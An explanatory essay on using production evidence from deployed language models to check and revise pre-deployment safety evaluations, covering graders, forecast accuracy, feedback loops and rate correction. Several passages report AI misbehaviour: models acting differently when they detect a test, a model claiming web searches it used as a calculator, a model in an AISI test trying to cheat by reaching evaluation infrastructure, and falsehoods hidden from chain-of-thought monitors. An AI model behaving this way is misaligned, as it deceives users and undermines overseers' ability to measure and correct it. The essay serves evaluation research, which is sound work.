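# Using evidence from deployed AI models to check and improve pre-deployment evaluations

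## Tests before release and what is seen after it

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of an AI model before its release, meant to judge how the model will behave in use. The models tested are mostly large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and agents that use software tools to work through tasks in many steps. A candidate model is one that a company is considering for release. After release, the model runs in production, the live service in which real users or staff work with it. What happens in production can show whether the test was right, though companies have only recently begun to use this evidence to check their tests.

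Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, describes a test as giving a model an input and then applying "grading logic" to its output. The grader can be code that checks whether a program runs, a person, or, increasingly, another model with written instructions on what to look for. In safety work, the grader usually just labels whether each output shows a given behaviour. Code is cheap to run and gives repeatable results, but it rejects good answers that nobody anticipated. Models can grade free text, but they need to be calibrated against human judgement, which is slow and expensive.

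A faulty grader can make a benchmark score misleading. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then noticed that the grader was marking down "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", and that some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce. After repairs, and with a less restrictive setup around the model, the score was 95%.

The usual measure of unwanted behaviour is prevalence, or how often the behaviour occurs, normally per 100,000 assistant turns (replies from the model). A prevalence of 10 per 100,000 means the grader flags one reply in 10,000.

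*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) names three parties who can run such tests: the developer's own staff, who know the model best and have the deepest access to it; outside researchers to whom the developer grants access; and independent auditors. The results help the developer decide whether to release the model and what guardrails to put around it. Product teams make smaller decisions of the same kind far more often. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes the choice a team at the streaming company Spotify faces after rewording a prompt or swapping a model. The team can ship the change, drop it, or send it to an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users the changed version and compares their results with everyone else's. An A/B test directly measures what happens to users, but by Anthropic's account it takes days or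 weeks and needs enough traffic to reach a clear answer.

Schultzberg's running example is a customer-support agent. The evaluation checks whether each sampled reply resolves the customer's ticket correctly under company policy. The outcome in production is whether the ticket stays resolved, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact from the customer within seven days. A correct reply that the customer cannot follow would pass the evaluation but leave the ticket unresolved.

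### The prediction inside a test result

A team that releases the support agent because it did well on 500 sample tickets is predicting that it will do well on the next 50,000, even if nobody writes the prediction down. The team is assuming that the test covers the conditions the model will meet, and that the model will behave under those conditions roughly as it did in the test. Either assumption can be false even if the other is true.

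Stress tests predict only what a model will do if someone tries a deliberately nasty prompt, not how many people will try one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers of their own company's models, separates two purposes that evaluations usually mix. One is to stress-test the model in situations that are very unlikely to occur in production. The other is to find out which misbehaviours the model has and how often they will occur. A model might fail on a fifth of the prompts in a stress test and still misbehave in only a handful of every 100,000 real replies, and both figures can be correct.

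Williams and colleagues find three weaknesses in using the usual tests to estimate how often a behavior occurs. The tests cover too narrow a range, their prompts are an unrepresentative sample of possible inputs, and models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

### What deployment teams see

The deployment team is the staff who run a model in production and see its failures, including product, operations, support and abuse-response staff. Their most valuable material is ordinary requests. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a framework mostly by Google staff, warns that real questions often differ dramatically from academic test sets, and that people change how they ask questions as they get used to a model. A test set that matched real use at release can therefore become less representative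 even if the model doesn't change.

People also use deployed models in long sessions. Some harms, such as an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, develop over weeks of conversation, so tests of single replies can't detect them. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an older count, which found that as of December 2023 fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered the interaction between people and the system.

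Real tool use is also hard to reproduce in a test. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a single agent run can depend on hundreds of tool calls, the state of a code repository, network responses and temporary faults. An evaluator has to imitate these or leave them out.

Complaints and incident reports reveal some of a deployed model's failures but miss others. Anthropic says user feedback brings up problems that nobody anticipated and provides real examples of them. It also says this feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe issues, and that users rarely explain what went wrong. A user who believes a plausible wrong answer has no reason to complain. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues therefore judge that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own to monitor AI in health. To measure how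 often a model fails, a team has to sample ordinary traffic and grade it.

Grading that traffic is harder than grading a test, where the right answer is usually known. Anthropic's comparison of methods lists "ground truth" as both a strength and a weakness of production monitoring, because the logs show how the agent actually performed but contain no answer key.

User conversations are private and labs usually cannot share them, so outside evaluators generally have no access to the most informative evidence, as OpenAI acknowledges. They can run a test, but they mostly cannot find out whether it predicted how the model behaved after release.

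### The feedback loop

Five steps connect test results and evidence from deployment in a loop: predict, release, measure, compare, and revise the test. The following example uses the support agent and invented numbers.

1. Predict. Before release, the evaluators write down what they expect in production, in a form that can turn out wrong. They might forecast that the agent will promise a refund against company policy in 20 of every 100,000 replies.
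2. Release. The company puts the agent into production and keeps a record of anything it changed after the test. If the forecast alarmed someone enough to add a filter, a lower rate in production does not show that the forecast was bad.
3. Measure. The deployment team samples real replies and runs the same grader on them, with the same instructions. A new grader would introduce a difference of its own.
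4. Compare. The sample shows 60 improper promises per 100,000, so the forecast was too low by a factor of three. The evaluators look for the reason. Perhaps the test had no customers who argue back, or perhaps the order database returned stale records that the test version never did.
5. Revise the test. The evaluators add the arguing customers, or make the imitation database less tidy, and run the new version on the next candidate model. That model's release then puts the revision to the test.

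Williams and colleagues built this kind of check into their method. They made their forecasts by deployment simulation, in which the candidate model writes the next reply in real past conversations. They finalized the grader's instructions before release and reran the measurement on production traffic afterwards.

Sometimes the comparison shows that the evaluators were measuring the wrong thing. Weidinger and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model's code passes its benchmark because it works, but monitoring shows that users often misunderstand and misapply it. The remedy is a new test of how legible the code is, since better estimates on the old benchmark would not have helped.

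If a bad test result keeps a model from release, no production data will show whether the result was right. Schultzberg makes a similar point about product changes. A team that ships or drops changes on test results alone stops collecting the outcomes it needs to check those decisions. He proposes sending a random share of such changes to an A/B test anyway. A company can do that with a reworded prompt, but hardly with a model it believes to be dangerous.

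### Repairing the product without revising the test

Most companies that run a model monitor it in some way, mostly to repair the product. Anthropic says that teams without evaluations usually wait for complaints, reproduce the fault by hand, fix it, and hope that nothing else broke. A team that has an evaluation can fall into much the same routine. Suppose engineers see the improper refunds and stop them by adding a line to the support agent's instructions. The evaluation that the agent passed is unchanged, so the next model with the same fault will pass it too. The smallest remedy is to turn the failure into a test case, which creates an incident-derived evaluation. A larger one is to investigate why the test set contained nothing like it.

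Infusion pumps, medical devices that deliver drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a programmed rate, offer a well-documented precedent. From 2005 through 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls, 14 of them in the most serious class. One software fault made a pump occasionally register a single press of the zero key as two zeros. In its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), the FDA conceded that it had mostly dealt with such failures case by case and that this "has not been adequate, and problems persist".

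So the agency moved to require more design information and more testing from manufacturers before a pump reaches the market. Its draft guidance recommended that they validate each design for the setting where it would be used, such as a hospital or a home. The final version, FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, came out in December 2014. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, quoted a passage in which FDA said it had concluded from reported adverse events and recalls that better verification and validation of designs could prevent many injuries.

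When FDA later called the initiative successful, it meant that it had carried out the actions it planned, which does not show whether pumps then failed less often. FDA's schedule would also be too slow for language models, because many new models would be deployed before a lesson from one could be applied. FDA took more than four years to get from the announcement to the final guidance, while the OpenAI study covers four successive model deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

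### Where the proposal came from

In AI, an early version of the idea appears in a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. The paper is about extreme risks, such as models that help with cyberattacks or weapons. They argued that nobody can fully anticipate how a model will interact with a complex environment, since users find new applications and new ways of prompting. Developers should therefore monitor inputs and outputs early in a deployment, collect incident reports, and "design and run new model evaluations inspired by these observations". The proposal covers measuring and revising, but not scoring how well the original evaluations had predicted events.

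In 2024 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, which suggests a way to score developers' predictions. A developer would see the results of one set of evaluations and then predict the results of a second set without running it. In Chan's example, a regulator asks the developer for a yes or no on each task in the second set. A developer who is right only about half the time is guessing, and the regulator might then demand more tests or stricter monitoring, or block release.

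The reasoning is that someone who cannot predict the results of further tests probably cannot predict the real world either. Success is weaker evidence that they can, because Chan's predictions are checked only against more laboratory tests, not production data. A developer could do well if both sets of tests were unrealistic in the same way. Chan also doubted whether the exercise was worth the effort, since a developer could run a wider range of evaluations instead.

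In 2025, Weidinger and colleagues described an "evaluation feedback loop", which compares the results of tests before release with monitoring after it and uses the differences to calibrate the tests. They drew on the history of other fields, including car safety, where the meaning of a "safe" car widened as evidence came in from the roads. Car safety focused first on drivers' errors, then on the design of the car, and in Europe it came to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

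One of their examples is that race-based failures recorded in MAUDE, FDA's incident database for medical devices, informed later guidance on who should take part in trials of such devices. But the guidance they cite, FDA's *Evaluation and Reporting of Age-, Race-, and Ethnicity-Specific Data* (2017), never mentions MAUDE. It traces its origins to a 2012 law, the report and action plan that followed from that law, and a 2015 public workshop. FDA found the shortage of data that the guidance is meant to address by reviewing its own approvals, where only 27% of the studies included an analysis by race or ethnicity. Incident records may have influenced the guidance in some other way, but the infusion pumps are a stronger precedent.

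By 2026, OpenAI's researchers were checking forecasts against production traffic. Elsewhere, using evidence from deployment to improve evaluations was still largely a recommendation. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues insist that findings from monitoring must feed back into evaluation priorities for the next version of a health model, and they call codifying this loop "the next frontier in algorithmic governance".

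## What it means for an evaluation to be accurate

Evaluators can check a test result against production only if they know what conclusion the result was meant to support. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recounts how psychologists dealt with the same problem. They first treated validity as a correlation, so a test was valid for whatever it predicted. The later view, which the paper traces to Messick in 1989, is that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. For example, a low failure rate might justify concluding that a model is safer than the last one, but not that it fails once in 10,000 replies.

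*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies psychologists' categories of validity to AI agents. A test has content validity if it covers the full scope of what it is meant to measure, not only the part that is easy to measure. It has criterion validity if its score correlates with something outside the test, and predictive validity, a form of criterion validity, if the score predicts performance in deployment. Construct validity requires, among other things, that the score move with related measures and not with unrelated ones.

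Someone who calls the support agent's evaluation accurate could mean any of six things:

- The grader labels replies as careful human reviewers would.
- The evaluation puts competing models in the right order.
- It correctly predicts whether a behaviour, such as improper refund promises, will become more or less common.
- It predicts the rate, so that a forecast of 20 per 100,000 replies means about 20 in production.
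- It covers every failure that matters.
- When a change to the agent raises the score, customers' results improve too.

### How one claim can hold while another fails

Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, would produce disallowed sexual content in 92.1 of every 100,000 turns. The rate in production was 110.2. The factor error, meaning the larger of forecast divided by outcome and outcome divided by forecast, was only 1.2. But the forecast got the direction of change from the previous model, GPT-5.2, wrong. The simulated rate fell from 100.3 to 92.1, while the real rate rose from 88.7 to 110.2.

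OpenAI's stress test for the same behaviour had the opposite fault. Its failure rate rose from 3.9% to 6.7%, which was the right direction, but the production rate the researchers calculated from the stress-test score was 53.9 per 100,000, about half the true figure.

The predicted direction of a change depends on the baseline. If the researchers had compared their simulated rate of 92.1 with the real rate for GPT-5.2, they would have predicted a rise. Comparing one simulation with another can be reasonable because it cancels any bias they share, but here it gave the wrong direction. Williams and colleagues call rate the most ambitious of their checks, because a good forecast of the rate would also give the direction. That holds only if the errors are smaller than the change. Sexual content rose by a factor of about 1.24, so two modest errors were enough to reverse the predicted direction.

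A grader can agree well with human labels overall and still give a misleading comparison between two versions of a model. In Schultzberg's example, the grader recognises 90% of good replies and 95% of bad ones. Suppose a new version of the support agent raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%, but in a style in which the grader recognises only 87% of the good ones. The measured pass rate then falls by a quarter of a percentage point, so the team sees a small loss despite a real gain of two points. Running more test tasks reduces the random error in this result but not the bias. One documented cause of such uneven grading is that models tend to favour their own outputs.

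If the same grader were equally inaccurate on both versions, the absolute scores would still be wrong, but every difference between versions would shrink by the same 15%. A team could still use the scores to compare changes, but not to measure how often customers get a bad reply.

An evaluation can have incomplete coverage even if its forecasts are perfect for every behaviour on its list. For example, GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that wasn't on the earlier list, which OpenAI's researchers named calculator hacking. The model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. A single serious failure of a new type in production is enough to disprove a claim of full coverage. Production data can never confirm such a claim, because a failure that hasn't been found may be rare, or the people looking for it may not have recognised it.

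### Schultzberg's four levels

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg sorts claims about validity by what they compare.

| Level | Unit of comparison | Usual evidence | Question about the support agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | One reply | The grader's labels beside human labels | Does the grader pass the replies that a human reviewer would pass? |
| Cross-system | A model | Benchmark scores beside human preferences | Do people also prefer the model with the better score? |
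| Unit | A user within one experiment | Score and outcome for the same user | Does a change affect a customer's result only through the score? |
| Trial | A change to the product | Effects on score beside effects on outcome, for many past changes | When a new prompt raises the score, do more tickets stay resolved? |

Evaluators usually check the output and cross-system levels. Schultzberg argues that shipping a change without an A/B test requires evidence at the trial level, which he calls trial-level surrogacy. The distinction comes from clinical trials, where a biomarker can correlate with survival across patients without predicting whether a treatment prolongs survival.

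He also proves that the unit and trial levels are independent. In a series of experiments on the support agent, every change might raise the scores of its replies. The higher-scoring replies might settle more tickets in half the experiments and fewer in the other half, perhaps because the replies in that half are correct but too long to read. Within each experiment the score could account for the whole effect on customers, yet a team that knew only that the next change had raised the score couldn't predict whether it would settle more tickets or fewer. Conversely, the change in score can match the change in outcome in every experiment even when individual users' scores are too noisy to account for their outcomes. Teams normally can't check the unit level, because they score replies to stored tickets, while the outcomes come from live customers.

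Precise measurement doesn't guarantee trial-level validity either. Schultzberg took 183 headline changes from past experiments at the website Upworthy and had a model rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The ratings and the click rates were both fairly precise, but the changes' effects on ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in their effects on clicks. This failure is unsurprising because clarity is not what makes people click, and an evaluation aimed at engagement might have done better.

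None of the four levels covers how often failures occur or whether the evaluation misses some kinds of failure. A product team choosing between two versions of a prompt can often do without this information, but a safety team needs it to know how much harm to expect and whether it has looked for the right kinds.

### The proposal to rank agents by predictive validity

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on agents for industrial maintenance, argues that leaderboards should stop ranking agents by average score. It proposes predictive validity instead, defined as the correlation between agents' ranks on a benchmark's tests and their ranks on tests outside the benchmark.

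Their main evidence is a competition with 149 teams, a public leaderboard and a hidden final evaluation. On the planning track, the ranking held up fairly well, with a correlation of 0.69 between public and hidden rankings across 20 teams, but scores fell by an average of 11.3 points between the public and the hidden evaluation. On the execution track, the correlation between rankings was −0.13 across 13 teams. With so few teams, the plausible range runs from −0.64 to 0.45, and the authors call this result only suggestive.

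One paper suggests three ways to test whether a ranking carries over, each harder than the last. Evaluators can hold back some scenarios from the same benchmark and check the ranking on them. They can rank agents on five parts of the benchmark and check the ranking on the sixth, for example moving from chillers to hydraulic pumps. Or they can reword the tasks, rename the equipment and add irrelevant details, which shouldn't affect an agent that has really solved the problem.

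A correlation describes a whole leaderboard, so it can't by itself rank one agent above another. Patel and colleagues therefore sketch a score for each agent. The score starts from the agent's average and subtracts penalties for a rank that varies between the outside tests and for uneven results across scenarios. The team has not settled the weights or tried the score at scale.

The name is also too strong for the proposal. *Measurement Without Validity* uses "predictive validity" to mean predicting performance in deployment. All three of these tests use only benchmark results, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data connecting their rankings to real outcomes such as false alarms, incidents or how often human operators override the agent. Chan's proposal has the same gap. Here too, a failure is more informative than a success, because an agent whose rank changes when the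 wording changes probably won't keep that rank in a factory.

Their paper also includes a warning about the grader. On 30 scenarios from one maintenance benchmark, agreement involving the model grader reached 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while human experts agreed with one another at 0.74 to 0.82. Rankings on two sets of tests could match closely simply because the same faulty grader scored both.

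### A stress test beside a production rate

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are difficult conversations taken from production. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), staff built the set around cases that existing models did not yet handle well, and its error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the prompts in the violence category, which covers disallowed depictions of graphic violence or injury. Williams and colleagues counted 13.7 replies with such depictions per 100,000 turns in production, so the failure rate in the test was more than 1,200 times the rate in production.

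The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model fails on 16.9% of prompts as hard as these and never on anything else. The production rate then implies that about 81 of every 100,000 turns are that hard, which is plausible.

Evidence against the test would have to come from real requests that resemble the test prompts. If the model failed on 2% of those requests, or on 60%, the test set would be a poor stand-in for the hard cases in real use.

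Failures in production cast more doubt on an evaluation when it used deliberately hard prompts and still found none. GPT-5.4 passed every Challenging Prompt on extremism, as the two previous models had, while the rate of extremism failures in production rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. The size of that rise is very uncertain, because the earlier rate is based on about two failures in a sample of roughly 200,000 replies. But if the grader labelled the new cases correctly, the prompts were either too easy or hard in ways that don't match what causes failures in ordinary use.

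Converting a stress-test score into a production rate adds a further claim, which production data can directly refute. Williams and colleagues made this conversion by fitting the relationship between stress-test scores and production rates in earlier models. It worked well for violence, giving a predicted rate of 12.1 per 100,000 when the actual rate was 13.7. For non-violent wrongdoing, where GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts, the predicted rate was 0.7 and the actual rate was 11.4. I would blame the conversion for that error before blaming the prompts.

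### A test of what a model can do when pushed

In some tests, evaluators try hard to bring out the most a model can do, for example to see whether it can find and exploit security holes. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a success on such a test proves the model can do at least that much, but a failure proves only that these evaluators, with these tools, did not get it to succeed.

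One example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On one benchmark, it exploited 5% of a common class of memory errors. When another project gave the same model better scaffolding (the software and tools around a model), it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

If an evaluation finds that a model can carry out an attack, months of production without one would not count against that finding. Perhaps nobody tried, safeguards stopped those who did, or someone succeeded and the company never noticed. But if an evaluation concludes that the model can't carry out the attack, a single user who gets it to do so is enough to refute that conclusion. The original score still describes what happened under the test's conditions. For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart say evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. By that standard,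 every attacker who gets more out of the model than the evaluators did is evidence against the evaluators' methods.

Evidence from deployment can still weaken a positive result by showing that the test tasks don't represent real work. A model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real tasks don't come from that set. If security staff keep seeing the model fail at similar work, the test tasks were a poor proxy for the job, even though the model solved 60% of them.

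### A warning that prevents its own confirmation

Doctors have run into this problem with models that predict patient outcomes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors who see the warning give fluids and hydrocortisone, which keep the blood pressure from falling. Anyone who later compares predictions with outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates the risk. More effective treatment makes the model look less accurate, so a hospital might drop a model that was saving lives. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* explains that the mismatch arises because the predictions came from a setting in which no model was prompting anyone to intervene.

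A prediction that matches the outcome can also mislead. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital reserves ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the transplant patients go without it and die. The next version of the model, trained on those deaths, puts their chances at zero. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after its introduction and still harm patients, and that a model that gets worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients may be helping them.

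Now suppose that evaluators forecast 60 improper refund promises per 100,000 replies from the support agent. The company adds a filter, and customers receive only 5. These figures measure different things, because the forecast was for the model without the filter. OpenAI's estimates from representative prompts also leave out other layers of protection, so it expected actual production rates to be lower.

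The useful evidence is the drafts the model wrote before the filter acted. If the deployment team grades them and finds about 60 improper promises per 100,000, the forecast was right and the filter is working. If the team finds 6 per 100,000, the forecast was ten times too high.

Some safeguards leave no such drafts, because they block the request before the model sees it or discourage users from asking. For these, the company needs a comparison group. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend trials in which randomly chosen hospital units use the model and others do not, though they concede that such trials are expensive, slow and sometimes unethical. A company could likewise switch off a filter against a minor fault for a random share of conversations, but it would be wrong to do this for serious harms. It can always write down two forecasts, one with the safeguard and one without, so that at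 least one describes the service it runs. This is a simple version of another of their recommendations, to predict the outcome under a stated treatment.

The problem is worse if the company responds to the warning by retraining the model, because the version that failed the test never reaches users. If the company releases no version at all, there is no production evidence either way. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

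### A forecast that is right because two errors cancel

Deployment simulation can be inaccurate because the old conversations differ from the ones the new model will have, or because the simulated environment differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues point out that these two errors can partly cancel each other out.

A forecast can match the outcome because two errors cancel. In a hypothetical case, the old conversations contain twice as many risky requests as the new ones will, and a fault in the simulated tools halves the rate of misbehaviour. The forecast and the outcome are both 20 per 100,000. If an engineer then repairs the tools and nothing else changes, the next forecast will be 40 and the outcome will still be 20, so improving the test will have made its forecast less accurate.

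The matching rates support the claim that this forecast was right, but they are much weaker evidence that the method behind it is sound. To find the hidden errors, the evaluators can rerun the simulation after release, using conversations from the new model's own production traffic. In the invented case, the rerun would give a rate of 10 per 100,000. The difference between 10 and the real rate of 20 is the error from the faulty tools, and the difference between 10 and the original forecast of 20 is the error from the outdated conversations. Williams and colleagues ran this check on GPT-5.4 and traced most of their largest errors to the simulated environment.

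A grader's mistakes can cancel in the same way. If 20 replies in 100,000 are truly bad, and the grader catches 10 of them and wrongly flags 10 good ones, it will report the right rate. Anyone who read the flagged replies would find that half were good.

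## How production data becomes a measurement, and how rare a failure it can show

To check a forecast of 20 improper refund promises per 100,000 replies, a deployment team needs to know how many such promises the support agent made and how many replies it wrote in total. Complaints and incident reports can't supply the total. A random sample of traffic gives both numbers, but the grader that labels the sample makes mistakes, which can outnumber the real cases if the behaviour is rare.

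### Five sources and their biases

Williams and colleagues randomly sampled about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's traffic between 12 and 26 March 2026. They had GPT-5 Thinking, an earlier OpenAI model, grade the last reply in each for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the sample was random, a wrong answer was as likely to be included if it pleased the user as if it angered them. But the sample leaves out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, as well as temporary chats, enterprise accounts and conversations with attached files. If people save their riskiest requests for temporary chats, the measured rate will be too low. The measured rate also depends on which weeks are sampled. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one earlier model's deployment than it did from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions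 during those months.

User reports come from people who notice a failure, find the feedback button and think it worth pressing. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 products that ask for feedback on AI features. Common problems were hard-to-find tools, unclear terms and little benefit to the person giving feedback. The number of reports therefore depends partly on the form, and a redesign could double it without any change in the model. Ratings also reflect what users like. In 2025 OpenAI reported that a signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped make a version of GPT-4o excessively flattering. A team that relied on thumbs-down ratings to detect flattery would probably have missed the problem.

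Support staff see the conversations that the agent hands over or that customers escalate. A customer who has just been promised an improper refund has no reason to ask for a human, so the staff may hear nothing until finance questions the payments. Employees who use the model themselves can describe a fault precisely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's experience of running that model internally shaped the safeguards for its public release. But employees use a model for different things than customers do, and engineers using a coding agent will rarely come across the failures that occur when a teenager asks for advice.

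Incident records over-represent failures that set off an alarm, because quieter ones may never be recorded. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a case from its own testing in which it accidentally gave a model an impossible cybersecurity task. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure, which triggered a security alert.

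Outcome metrics, such as the share of tickets that stay resolved, don't depend on anyone reporting a fault. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) points out that these metrics can expose failures that measurements of the model miss. A recommendation system can keep its accuracy in offline tests while its users become less satisfied. But outcomes have many causes, and rare failures barely affect them. If 30% of the support agent's tickets reopen within a week, the number that reopen in 100,000 tickets will typically vary by about 145 through chance. Sixty improper refund promises would be too few to detect against that variation, even if every one of them reopened a ticket.

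### Silence from the users of AI scribes

AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's notes. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied 50,123 appointments in a large US hospital system, where 470 physicians used one such product. The physicians could comment on each note inside the app, and did so for 467 appointments (0.93%). Only 55 physicians commented, and one of them wrote 151 of the comments.

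The researchers set aside 77 comments unrelated to safety and sorted the rest by topic. The largest group was 72 comments about medication, including wrong doses and misspelled drug names. Dividing 72 by the 50,123 appointments gives 144 medication errors per 100,000 appointments, but this is nearly useless as an error rate. The 415 physicians who sent no comments may have received accurate notes or, as Dai and colleagues point out, may have corrected mistakes without reporting them. If physicians reported one medication error in 20, the true rate would be almost 3%.

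The comments are also a poor guide to which errors are most common. The second-largest group was about sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented so often. A developer who wrote new tests in proportion to the comments would write many sleep-medicine cases.

More physicians answered when the hospital system asked them directly. It surveyed everyone using an AI scribe, most of whom had other vendors' products, and 279 physicians responded. Some described invented diagnoses and examination findings, while others said the notes needed little editing. The survey still couldn't provide a failure rate.

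Even so, 72 comments about medication are enough to justify adding medication errors to a test. To learn how often these errors occur, the hospital could draw 500 appointments at random and have clinicians check the notes against recordings. If 3% of the notes contained a medication error, the clinicians would find about 15.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Few monitoring tools come with good evidence of how well they work in production. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contained no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in a live service.

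A grader's sensitivity is the share of bad replies it flags, and its specificity is the share of good replies it does not flag. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It would correctly flag 9 of the 10 bad replies and wrongly flag about 100 of the 99,990 good ones. Only 9 of the roughly 109 flags would be correct, and the measured rate would be almost 11 times the true rate.

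A team that knows both numbers can correct the rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is one minus the specificity, or 0.001 here. The correction gives (0.00109 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), which is 0.0001, or 10 per 100,000. Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

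When a behaviour is rare, its estimated rate depends heavily on the specificity. The same 109 flags imply 21 bad replies per 100,000 if the specificity is really 99.91%, but a number slightly below zero if it is 99.89%. To estimate the specificity to within a hundredth of a percentage point, people would have to label nearly 400,000 good replies.

Reading the flagged replies takes much less work and doesn't require the team to know the specificity. A reviewer who reads all 109 finds the 9 real cases, and dividing 9 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimated total of 10.

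It does need the sensitivity, which is harder to check because the missed cases are scattered among the unflagged replies, at a rate of one per 100,000 in this example. AISI had the same difficulty with a monitor for cheating in its evaluations. It tested the monitor on cheating that staff had found by hand, and reported the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Cheating that people can find by hand is probably easier for a monitor to detect, so this kind of test is likely to overstate the sensitivity.

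Some of OpenAI's graders must be far more specific than the one in the example. Williams and colleagues measured unsafe replies about self-harm at 3.7 per 100,000, so the grader can't have wrongly flagged more than 3.7 safe replies per 100,000. That puts its specificity above 99.99%. But two false flags per 100,000 would still account for more than half of the measured rate. Williams and colleagues validated their graders, but they acknowledge that the procedures behind the published rates may be imperfect.

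A single accuracy score can hide this problem. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, multiplies the true positive rate (sensitivity) by the true negative rate (specificity). The grader in the example would score 0.90, and so would a grader with its sensitivity and specificity swapped, although the second would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every 100,000 replies. Such a score can be useful for comparing monitors on test sets with many examples of bad behaviour, but it is a poor basis for choosing a monitor to measure rare failures.

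### One grader on both sides of the release

Because Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, a grader's mistakes affect both the forecast and the measured outcome. If a grader misses half of all cases both times, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 will match a measured rate of 10 per 100,000, even though the true rate is 20 per 100,000 both before and after release.

False positives can make a bad forecast look good. Suppose the candidate model misbehaves in 5 of every 100,000 simulated replies but in 20 of every 100,000 real ones after release. The forecast is too low by a factor of four. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag about 104 replies per 100,000 in the simulation and 118 in production, and about 100 of the flags in each case would be false. Judged by the flags alone, the forecast would appear too low by a factor of only 1.13.

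To catch this, people have to check the labels on simulated and real replies separately. The grader may also be less accurate on one set than the other, for example because real tool results are messier than simulated ones.

### Graders that read the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

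Williams and colleagues gave their graders the model's full reasoning for every category of misaligned behaviour, and some of these categories depend on it. For instance, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it is not. If a later model told the same falsehoods but no longer wrote down that they were false, the measured rate would fall towards zero even though users would be no better off.

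It is less clear how much the graders depend on reasoning in general. In one experiment with public conversations, Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the graders. The average factor error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A model's reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report AISI published on 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. Developers typically have one frontier model monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning, according to AISI's post about the report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

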